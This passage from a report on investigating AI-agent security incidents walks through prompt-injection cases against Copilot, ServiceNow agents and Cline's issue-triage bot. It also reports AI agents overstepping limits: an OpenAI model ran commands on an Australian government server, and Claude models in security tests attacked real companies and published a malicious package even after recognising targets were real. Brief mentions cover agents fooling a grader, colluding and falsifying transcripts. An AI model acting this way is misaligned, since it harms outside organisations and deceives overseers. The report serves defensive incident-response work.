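| Categorising agent | Read the text and sought help | Pause it until the planted text is out of its reach |
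| Record-management agent | Copied the confidential ticket | Remove its power to edit records without approval |

The account used to write the text may be stolen, so suspending it shouldn't count as a finding against its owner. The analyst also has to undo what the agents did. If they gave someone the administrator role, that person will still have it after the agents stop. If ticket A contained a password, someone has to change that password. AppOmni (2025) advertises that its product can quarantine "malicious users", and a customer should check whether this means the person who wrote the text or the person who started the session, who is the victim in this attack.

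The practical response to EchoLeak would have been to find the email in every mailbox and remove it. The company had no attacker's account to suspend, and suspending the employee's would have achieved little. Blocking the outgoing route would have been awkward because it used a Microsoft Teams address. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Withdrawing Copilot would presumably have stopped it, but the company would have lost the service until Microsoft fixed the flaw. The analyst would also have needed to replace any passwords or keys in the material Copilot had read.

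### The Cline release and the token that stayed active

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, built on Claude, to triage the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its temporary machine. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the software put each report's title directly into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could give the agent instructions by writing them in the title.

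The agent had little formal authority. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), it could read the code and edit reports but not change the code. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published Cline's nightly versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to load them and then steal that job's credentials. Nobody had delegated publishing power to the triage agent, so a record of its permissions would not have revealed this route.

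Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. The company removed the agent and started replacing the credentials on 9 February, within 30 minutes of his public disclosure. Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of software packages. The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers and was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads.

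Cline confirms that the token was stolen and used, but the evidence that a planted instruction led to its theft is circumstantial. Khan found failures in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February that suggested someone had tampered with the cache, possibly using a tool that Khan himself had published. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that an account called "glthub-actions", a near copy of a GitHub name, opened and closed a series of test reports on 31 January. Rizwan presents the agent's weakness as the explanation, but mostly describes what an attacker could have done with it. Khan states in the AI Incident Database that he did his own testing on a copy of the project.

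Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the release contained no malicious code. That fairly describes what the intruder did, but the intruder could have used the same token to deliver something much worse. Rizwan also says that OpenClaw posed no security risk, which is generous, since the report that LWN quotes describes it as an agent with full access to the system, and users had not agreed to install it.

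The stolen token still worked because the team had deleted the wrong npm token while replacing credentials on 9 February, leaving the exposed one active. The team checked npm's management page, but that view didn't show the exposed token and listed no active ones. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and found no unauthorised releases. It was right about the releases, but an audit of past releases couldn't show whether the token still worked.

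Cline now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each new release carries a signed record of the code and the automated job that produced it. If the team had tried the old token after Khan's warning, it would probably have found the mistake about six days before the altered release.

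## Incident, defect or misconfiguration: the Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

In the Copilot, ServiceNow and Cline cases, the danger came from a person planting instructions for someone else's agent. An agent can also break into another organisation's systems while doing the job its owner gave it, with no attacker involved. The analyst must then decide whether to call this a security incident, a defect in the agent or a mistake in its setup.

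Forrester describes a choice between starting an incident response and creating a ticket in Jira, a program that software teams use to track bugs. The choice matters because incident responders warn the people affected, whereas a ticket normally goes to the developers who will correct the agent's behaviour, and nobody outside the company hears about it.

Forrester exaggerates when it says security leaders have never faced such a choice before. A team that finds a customer database open to the internet has to fix the setting and find out whether anyone copied the data. The official American definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker.

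Companies may now have to make this decision about their own software more often than before. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled one case through conventional incident response and disclosed it the next day, but regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as another instance of misalignment, meaning behaviour that the people running the agents did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. It is writing a framework, but some safety researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) doubt that a voluntary one will be enough.

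### A question about skin medicines

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. OpenAI did not intend to release this model, which ran without the full safeguards of its public products.

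The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It did so between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

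The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

Neither Services Australia nor OpenAI noticed at the time. OpenAI found the breach in August, when it searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims after the Hugging Face intrusion. The search also turned up activity at three other Australian agencies, and the four cases show how difficult it can be to decide whether an agent exceeded its authority:

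| Agency | What OpenAI says its agents did | Did they exceed their authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on a server and retrieved non-public files | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics | Probably, since finding a key isn't permission to use it, but OpenAI says this depends on the agency's access policies |
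| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime map, which supplies credentials to browsers, and received settings and job logs | Unclear, because the tool supplied the credentials but the agency probably didn't mean the public to read its logs |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to be public, and failed to get past access controls | Not by downloading public statistics, but the agents had no evident permission to try to bypass the controls |

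A ticket might be enough for the downloads from the Institute. The failed attempts to bypass its controls deserve more attention, because the same behaviour succeeded at Services Australia soon afterwards.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. This establishes that the agent lacked authority for what it did on the Medicare portal, but not why it did it. An analyst would still want to know whether the agent's instructions included the rule about published statistics or its developers only expected the agent to follow it. If the instructions included the rule, the agent broke it; if they did not, the developers had left a gap in the task envelope, though that would not have entitled the agent to run commands on a government server.

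### The month before the email

According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it, using an address for members of the public to report possible security flaws.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It also said an OpenAI model had already used the flaw to read internal files, so a careful reader could have recognised an incident. But Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and treated it as a report of a potential vulnerability. Its staff began validating the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did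 not hear about it until nine days after the email.

The agency could have escalated the message faster, but OpenAI made that harder by reporting a completed intrusion through a channel for possible flaws. The validation work was still necessary, but it would have been more urgent if OpenAI had written in the first line that an outside agent had run commands on the agency's server in June.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

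A company has some reason to check its facts first, since a mistaken warning can send another organisation's staff looking for an intruder who was never there. But the extra month did not produce a reliable account. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but by 28 September OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have put off replacing its passwords and keys. A short notice in August, warning it to assume that the agent had seen any credentials on the server, would have been more useful.

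OpenAI told the hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), it is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. The review's size helps explain why OpenAI did not find the Medicare breach until August, but not why it then said nothing about it for a month.

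Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to examine why government systems failed to detect the agent. Many of the details about the email come from almost 100 pages of correspondence that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. By then the government had set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review, and the case had strengthened its argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

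### What Anthropic had told its models

The Medicare agent's task was to research a real question, whereas Anthropic's models were supposed to be attacking imaginary companies. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

All three models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the machines were connected to the internet, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests. The false description of the environment affected each model differently.

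Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched the domain name of a real company. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't lead it to stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

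Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It built a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public package library for Python. It needed an email address to register for a PyPI account, and tried to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

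Before publishing the package, Mythos 5 noted that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because its machine gave the year as 2026. When scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the test.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

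Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Good evidence supports this as an explanation of how the models got out, since they used an open connection that, according to the prompt, didn't exist. OpenAI has also disclosed that a misconfigured test at Irregular let its models reach the internet, so the problem was not unique to Claude.

The misconfiguration is a weaker explanation of what happened after a model recognised a real target. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real, so the misconfiguration can't fully account for its later actions. An analyst should therefore divide each run at the first clear sign of recognition and assess the tool calls before and after that point separately. For Opus 4.7, the earlier part is mainly a problem with the test, and the later part is also a defect in the model. Mythos 5 is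 harder to classify because it suspected the target was real but then reasoned that it wasn't. Anthropic accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

In both companies' cases, the model's purpose stayed much the same while other controls failed:

| Case | Purpose | Authority | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | Still looking for a spending figure | Exceeded when it ran commands on the server | The portal's own access controls failed |
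| Opus 4.7 | Still looking for the flag | Exceeded from the first attack, and knowingly in the later part | The test was open to the internet |
| Mythos 5 | Still looking for the flag | Exceeded when it published the package and used the stolen credentials | The test was open to the internet |
| Internal research model | Still looking for the flag, until it stopped | Exceeded before it stopped | The test was open to the internet |

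Anthropic could authorise its models to attack a simulated company, but not a real one. A model's mistaken belief may explain its conduct and help developers choose a remedy, but it doesn't change what the other system's owner had permitted. The first steps for the owner of a stolen credential are the same whether the agent was malicious, mistaken or obedient, although Forrester recommends adapting the response to an agent's intent.

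### A fourth case outside the first search

Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. In August, staff gathering material for METR discovered the omission and found a fourth intrusion in the missing set, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

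Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring, particularly because the search found the known cases again. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so METR's planned outside review is a useful check.

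Anthropic was much quicker than OpenAI to warn the organisations it had identified. It began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on Friday and contacted the organisations on Monday. At first it could reach only two, and neither had detected the intrusion. By September, it had notified everyone affected by any of the four incidents.

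### Fields for an incident report

A report on such a case has to record what the agent did in enough detail for someone else to test the classification. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) propose a list of fields, based on contributions from 23 experts, in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They wrote it mainly for agents that an attacker has compromised, but suggest their description of the agent could also serve for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

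Several of their fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. A report would list the tools an agent could use and the tools it did use, with the arguments and responses. It would also separate theoretical autonomy, meaning what the design let the agent do without a human, from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. These pairs help an analyst distinguish a bad decision by the agent from a permission it should never have had.

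Some of the fields might contain the following:

| Field | Medicare portal | Mythos 5's package |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the agent | The research question, and any rule about sources | The claim that the environment was a simulation without internet access |
| Trust boundaries | The public reporting page and the server behind it | The test network and the real internet |
| Data read and written | Internal files, credentials and statistics read, and files written | The security company's credentials read, and a package published |
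| Authentication tokens | None needed to enter, though the agent later retrieved credentials | An account the model had registered, and the stolen credentials |
| Delegation chain | A task from OpenAI, with no permission from Services Australia to run commands | A task from Anthropic, with no permission from the owners of the 15 systems |

The list needs two more items for these cases. The first is the actual state of the agent's environment, recorded beside what the agent had been told. Without it, a report on Mythos 5 could include the full prompt and still miss the misconfiguration. The second is the effect on outsiders, including who they are, when the agent reached them, when the company found out and when it told them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the agent in detail, but their table has no fields for effects on outsiders.

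They also distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the report it sends out. A full transcript may contain working passwords or another organisation's data, so the published report should identify a stolen token without reproducing it. For standard reports they prefer fixed categories to narrative text, because narrative is more likely to reveal private details. That makes sense for a public database, but Services Australia would have needed a narrative too, because it could not have worked out which files to check from a category such as "unauthorised access".

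How long the company keeps the evidence is just as important. The EU rules that Pustozerova and colleagues cite require logs to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic's January intrusion came to light in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

Legal reporting duties may not settle the classification either. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a compromise counts only if it leads to certain kinds of harm. A breach like the one in Australia, where OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read medical records, might not qualify. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing they would welcome. For classification, a duty triggered by unauthorised access would be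 better than one that requires proof of harm, because the affected organisation is often best placed to find the harm.

### A decision sequence

An analyst could classify a case in five steps, and should open an incident provisionally while the answers are uncertain.

1. Establish the harm. Pause the activity, save the evidence, and find out what the agent read, changed, exposed or left behind. The absence of personal records doesn't rule out harm, since a stolen credential can let somebody in later.

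2. Compare each action with the authority behind it. Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it, which for an outside system means its owner. The agent's beliefs are relevant to the cause but can't supply missing permission. Patel recommends marking each logged action as approved by a human or carried out automatically, which would show whether a person had made the decision. If the agent stayed within its authority and harmed nobody, a defect ticket is enough.

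3. Look for third parties. Unauthorised access to someone else's system should count as an incident even if the damage seems slight. An internal case, such as the AI analyst that queried payroll data at Patel's unnamed firm, needs more judgement. The firm could handle it with a ticket to narrow the agent's access if the data went no further. If the agent had copied salaries into a case file that other staff could read, the firm should treat it as an incident and consider whether it has to tell the employees.

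4. Notify those affected as soon as there is good evidence of access, and use a contact who can act on it. The first message should give the time, the system, the known actions and the credentials to replace, and say which facts are still uncertain. Corrections can follow. If nobody acknowledges the message within a day, telephone the organisation or go through the national cyber security authority.

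5. Open a repair ticket for each cause, whether or not the case is an incident. In Anthropic's case, one ticket would cover a test of the network connection before each evaluation, another a prompt that says which systems are in scope, and a third the training of models to stop when they recognise a real target. For the Medicare portal, Services Australia had to fix the flaw in its server and OpenAI had to correct the behaviour that led its agent to exploit it. The analyst should close a ticket only after someone has recreated the original conditions safely and confirmed that the repair works.

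## What the cases have in common, and how the work differs from alert triage

Investigators and researchers have published enough detail about seven cases to compare them. EchoLeak and the ServiceNow attack were demonstrations, so the last column shows what would have slowed an analyst down in those two cases.

| Case | First signal | Planes crossed | Change of purpose | Change of authority | Decisive evidence | What delayed the answer |
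|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | A port-sweep alert at OpenAI, and later a correlation of signals at Hugging Face | All five | From solving a test to fooling its scorer | Stolen credentials and new administrator accounts | Credentials that both companies had found, and the agents' messages and reasoning | OpenAI's staff held different parts of the evidence |
| GTG-1002 | Sustained activity on Claude accounts | All five | None established for the agent, whose operators meant to spy from the start | Stolen credentials | The order of the operators' requests | Each request looked like ordinary security testing |
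| EchoLeak | A researcher's report | Instructions, tool calls, data, infrastructure | From answering an employee to obeying an outsider's email | The outsider gained the use of the employee's access | Company data inside an image address | The browser sent the data, so Copilot's tool calls looked harmless |
| ServiceNow | A researcher's test | Instructions, tool calls, identity, data | From categorising one ticket to copying another | A ticket's author gained the use of an administrator's privileges | The ticket's text and its author | The log would name the administrator |
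| Cline release | A researcher's warning | Identity and infrastructure, and probably instructions and tool calls | Possible but unproven | A stolen publishing token | The exposed token still worked | The team deleted the wrong token |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's search of old runs | Tool calls, identity, data, infrastructure | None apparent | Commands on a server without its owner's permission | OpenAI's records of the run | Neither side noticed, and OpenAI then waited a month to report it |
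| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's search of old runs | All five | None | Attacks on systems outside the test | The prompt's description of the network, compared with the real connection | A misunderstanding about whether the machines were online |

In all seven cases, an agent or the person behind it used authority for a purpose nobody had granted it for. Only three cases have enough evidence to establish that the agent's purpose changed, and in two of those a researcher had set out to change it. An analyst who is short of time should therefore check authority first, especially since the evidence about it is usually firmer.

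Monitoring provided the first signal in only two of the seven cases, the Hugging Face intrusion and GTG-1002. Researchers provided it in three, and OpenAI and Anthropic found the other two by searching old runs. An Agent SOC that only responded to alerts would probably miss many incidents, so it should also search past runs regularly.

Even an accurate alert may not help if it is then mishandled, as happened at two companies. The training organisation SANS has summarised a debrief by the victim of an agent intrusion in July 2026. The summary doesn't name the company, but the details match Hugging Face. Alerts came in over a weekend with the wrong severity, so nobody on call received a page. OpenAI's responders had also received an accurate alert two weeks earlier and let the run continue.

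These seven cases are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because they are the ones somebody chose to publish. Most came from AI developers and security researchers. A company whose invoice agent overpays a supplier has little reason to tell anyone, and the closest published example is the payroll queries at Patel's unnamed firm. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, credential theft and other cheap methods to sophisticated attacks on models. The newer cases partly fit this pattern, since at least four involved stolen credentials.

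### Kinds of incident that cross planes

An ordinary SOC can usually handle an incident that stays within one plane. The harder cases involve a mismatch between planes or between runs, and an analyst can use the mismatch to recognise the kind of incident.

| Kind of incident | Mismatch | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The agent's actions follow text that its user did not write | EchoLeak, ServiceNow, possibly Cline |
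| Authority borrowed through delegation | The credential names a person who did not decide on the action | ServiceNow, EchoLeak |
| A task pursued beyond its limits | The actions serve the task, but the system's owner has not permitted them | Medicare portal, Hugging Face |
| Coordination among agents | The cause of a step in one run lies in another run | Hugging Face |
| Human misuse | The operator's stated purpose does not explain the order of the requests | GTG-1002 |
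| A misdescribed boundary | The prompt describes an environment that the network records contradict | Anthropic's tests |

One case can involve several of these. Planted instructions and borrowed authority often occur together, but removing the planted text leaves the borrowed authority in place.

An agent that goes beyond its task and one that was misinformed about the task's boundary can produce identical lists of tool calls, because both attack a system they shouldn't have touched. The difference is what the agent had in its context. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was misinformed at first, but went beyond its task during its runs when it recognised that the target was real and carried on.

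Coordination problems are the hardest to find by testing agents one at a time. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can arise from the interaction between components that each perform as expected. The ServiceNow agents fit this description, since the company told the researcher that their behaviour was intended. Pustozerova and colleagues also list conflict, miscoordination and collusion as separate ways for groups of agents to fail. Collusion was the main problem on the message board in the Hugging Face case, although one agent vetoed another's plan.

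A case similar to human misuse occurs when an authorised employee gives an agent a dangerous instruction and the agent carries it out. Pustozerova and colleagues say this may or may not count as a security incident, depending on which threats the organisation set out to guard against. It seems sensible for an Agent SOC to investigate such cases anyway, because the analyst can't tell an honest mistake from abuse without looking at the context.

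The list is probably incomplete. Pustozerova and colleagues name other possible origins of an incident, including a malicious tool, a malicious agent that receives delegated work, and faulty communication between agents, though none of the seven cases clearly began with one of these. They also warn about poisoned memory, where an attacker changes what an agent stores and the agent acts on it later. If done gradually, such an attack could last longer than the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

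### Compared with alert triage

SANS argues that "the playbook has not changed" but that defenders now have to run it much faster. Asked at the debrief whether its response had been just the standard playbook at higher speed, the victim mostly agreed. SANS has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells training in that playbook, but the victim's answer is still good evidence about what it is like to be attacked by an agent. An organisation investigating its own agent also has to ask what instructions it gave the agent and whose authority the agent held.

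| | Alert triage | Agent investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An alert about an account or machine | A run, or several linked runs, with the delegation chain |
| Starting question | Is the alert genuine? | What was the action for, and who permitted it? |
| Evidence | Mostly records the SOC already collects | Those records plus instructions, transcripts and often other organisations' logs |
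| Baseline | How this person or machine normally behaves | What somebody approved for this task |
| Time pressure | A decision within minutes | A pause within minutes, then an explanation over days or weeks |
| Containment | Reset the password or isolate the machine | Also remove planted text, narrow permissions, cancel derived tokens and stop related runs |
| Closing verdict | Real threat, false positive or harmless activity | Separate findings on harm, authority, purpose and cause |

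The unit of analysis may also grow during an investigation. A SANS workshop has analysts investigate a swarm of agents that keeps creating new identities, accounts and infrastructure. They detect, verify, triage, scope and analyse, returning to scoping whenever the evidence changes. In the Hugging Face case, an analyst who had fixed the scope at one ExploitGym run would have left out most of the agents involved.

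Setting a baseline for agents is difficult, as a sample rule from SC Media illustrates. The rule flags an agent if any of four conditions holds:

- its credential comes from an unexpected environment;
- it uses a tool outside its task envelope;
- its output exceeds the historical average by more than three standard deviations;
- it makes more calls to other services than its delegation allows.

EchoLeak would probably have passed all four, because Copilot used the employee's normal session and its usual search, produced an answer of ordinary length and made no outside call. The rule could catch the ServiceNow attack only if the company had defined the envelope for each task, because an envelope for the whole team of agents would include the power to edit records.

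The third condition would also produce false alarms. If an agent's output followed a normal distribution, about 1.35 in every thousand ordinary runs would exceed the limit, so an agent with a thousand runs a day would average more than one false alert a day. Real output is likely to include more very large values than a normal distribution predicts, which would trigger more false alerts. SC Media acknowledges that broad rules tire analysts with legitimate unusual behaviour, while narrow rules miss new kinds of failure.

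Speed matters most for the decision to stop an agent. SANS estimates from other organisations' research that AI attacks gain privileges and move through networks about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. That figure doesn't apply to a whole intrusion. In the July case, the attacker probed slowly for about three days, blending in with the company's own automation, before the parallel attack began on the fourth day. A SOC therefore has to look for slow probing over several days and still be able to stop an attack quickly once it spreads.

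Many organisations are not ready for that decision. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident. The poll covered AI systems in general. Some respondents may not have needed to know the halting time for their jobs, but the person on call would need it immediately.

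The verdict in an agent case also has to record several findings separately. A triage analyst can normally close a case after deciding whether the alert described a real threat. In an agent case, the alert may be accurate, the credential valid, the agent's purpose unchanged and the harm serious, and a single label would leave out at least one of those findings.

### What carries over from the ordinary SOC

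Investigating agents takes most of the same equipment as alert triage. SC Media recommends that companies build on their existing SIEM, identity systems and the software that monitors laptops and servers, and feed them records of tool calls, task envelopes and delegations. It warns that a separate system for agents would become "a second console nobody watches". OpenAI's experience supports the warning, because different teams there held the evidence about agents and about servers.

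The basic habits also remain useful. According to SANS, the attacker in the July intrusion stole credentials rather than creating its own. The victim cut off the attacker's remote control, replaced every credential and rebuilt about a third of its environment. A company can practise these steps without knowing anything about language models. SANS suggests picking a service account (an account that software uses) at random and timing how long it takes to find out what it has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

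Decoys may become more valuable. SANS argues that an agent issuing thousands of commands will use a fake credential that a careful human would avoid, and the victim said it should have had decoys. The argument is plausible for an agent that tries everything it finds, but less certain for one that has reason to suspect a trap, such as the Hugging Face agents, which expected a grader to read their transcripts.

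### The skills the cases called for

An analyst has to read transcripts sceptically, because agents had falsified parts of some that METR and Redwood Research examined. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows what a company logs may design an attack that the logs don't record. SANS asks whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering, and few teams could prove it.

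Joining logs takes both technical and interpretive skill. Hugging Face's investigators had to match commands from recovered logs with records from their own servers. Even when the times and identifiers match, the records may describe an action at different levels. In an example from Pustozerova and colleagues, a web agent's log records a click on part of a page, but an analyst needs to know that the click pressed the "approve" button. Without a saved copy of the page, the analyst may be unable to establish this later.

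An analyst needs to trace tokens and grants. In the Cline case, the team revoked a token, but not the one that had leaked. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording which identity an agent used for each tool call, and whether it acted with a user's permissions or its own. An analyst who can read these records can work out which credential to revoke.

The analyst should know how models fail, but doesn't need to be able to build one. A model may lose an instruction in a long conversation, invent a result or behave differently on the next run. It may also explain away evidence. Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook real malware scanners for scripted actors in a test. An analyst who expected an intruder to know what it was attacking would struggle to make sense of that.

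Testing rival explanations mattered most in the dispute over the Hugging Face agents' motive. It helps to write down what each explanation predicts before searching for evidence. For example, if the agents only wanted the benchmark's answers, they should have lost interest once they had them.

Investigations this large also require someone to check an AI model's analysis. In the METR and Redwood inquiry, GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of a chart. Mulder, an investigation agent that won a SANS hackathon, links every finding to the underlying evidence, and the runner-up, TRUDI, uses a second review to look for unsupported claims. Both features help an analyst check the findings the software made, but to discover what it missed, a person has to read some of the material it did not flag.

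How investigators report uncertainty can affect what the victim does next. OpenAI first told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later said the model had retrieved some. Investigators who report "no evidence" should also say what they searched and what they had yet to examine.

### Who defines or teaches these skills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the NICE Framework, a catalogue that employers use to describe security jobs. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for its AI Security area, and 31 of the knowledge statements and seven of the skill statements were newly written. The area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is much broader than investigating them. A 2025 draft, quoted in Network Intelligence's *Impact of AI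 on Cybersecurity Jobs*, included skill in spotting possible mistakes or hallucinations in a model's output, which would help an analyst check AI-produced findings.

Neither that update nor the next one created a role for investigating agents. In April, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added only one role, which concerns supply chain risk. NIST has also described work to include AI in existing roles. That approach would suit an Agent SOC, since most of the job extends what incident responders already do.

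ISACA offers a certification in AI security management, the AAISM. Two of its 22 supporting tasks are directly about incidents. They are to establish processes for investigating, documenting and reporting incidents, and for handling them from containment to recovery. A third task covers human oversight of what goes into and comes out of AI systems. None of the 22 mentions reading an agent's transcript or tracing a delegation. A manager with this certificate should know that the company needs an investigation procedure, but may not be able to carry one out.

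The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology companies and other employers led by Cisco, gives a closer description. Network World's *AI agents are reshaping the threat landscape, shifting IT skills requirements* reports that the consortium expects SOC analysts to use records from AI systems in investigations, recognise and respond to prompt injection, supervise agents and validate AI output. Much of this concerns the agentic SOC. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a workforce that sets objectives and limits for agents.

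The consortium also identifies an emerging role, the "AI forensics expert", who investigates AI systems after they fail, cause harm or face a legal challenge. This person would examine training data, model weights, prompt histories and logs for signs of bias, poisoning or tampering. The required skills include digital forensics, machine learning, Python and legal analysis, but they don't specifically cover identity systems or delegated authority, a serious omission for agent cases. An expert with only the listed skills might explain why the ServiceNow agents followed the planted text but fail to work out whose permissions they were using.

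SANS comes closest to teaching the practical work, though mostly in workshops and parts of courses. For one of its summits, it scheduled a workshop in which participants trace a stolen credential into agents on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, and reconstruct the chain of events. Participants practise joining logs and tracing access. In *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (2026), a workshop from SANS's FOR508 forensics course, participants direct an AI investigator and approve or reject each finding before it enters the case.

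Full courses seem slower to change. SANS (2026) ends one section of FOR608, a course on incident response in large organisations, with a discussion of AI that includes agents and MCP servers. SANS (2026) also listed the courses for a large training event in December. One covers security automation and has a certification for AI automation engineers, but no course title mentions investigating AI agents. This was only one event, and a course can cover a subject that its title doesn't mention.

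The training company Tonex does name this work in its two-day course, *Agentic AI Forensics & Incident Response (A-AFIR) Fundamentals Training*. Tonex promises to teach professionals how to investigate what agents stored, which tools they called and how they coordinated. Those are the right subjects, but two days is only enough for an introduction, and a course description is not evidence that graduates can do the work.

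Employers don't yet agree on what to ask for when hiring for jobs that combine AI and security. In October, ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff, announced a coalition to help employers describe and fill these jobs. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, says a bank still describes them very differently from a hospital (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). Beale hopes the coalition will have its first toolkits by spring 2027, though it won't write new standards. ISC2 is also preparing an AI security certification.

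Many employers have not trained their existing staff either. In the SANS workforce survey covered in Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026), 54 per cent of respondents had AI security policies but only 38 per cent provided comprehensive AI security training. An employer could start now by combining existing training in forensics and identity systems with exercises on its own agents. For example, it could give an analyst the records of a finished run with one log missing, and ask who authorised each action, which explanations remain possible and what evidence would decide between them.

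## Who should do this work: existing analysts, a separate team or AI systems

A company can have its existing SOC analysts investigate its agents, set up a separate team to do it, or have AI systems read the records while people check the findings. Large companies will probably combine these arrangements, so they need to decide who should do each part of the work.

### The case for the existing SOC

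To make sense of an alert about an agent, analysts need to know which account and machine the agent used and who owns them. SC Media recommends sending agent records to the SOC's existing tools mainly because those tools already hold this information. It also recommends extending the software that learns each employee's normal behaviour to cover agents. It advises companies to check that an agent platform can export its records to these tools before they buy it. Otherwise, they may have to use a separate console for agents.

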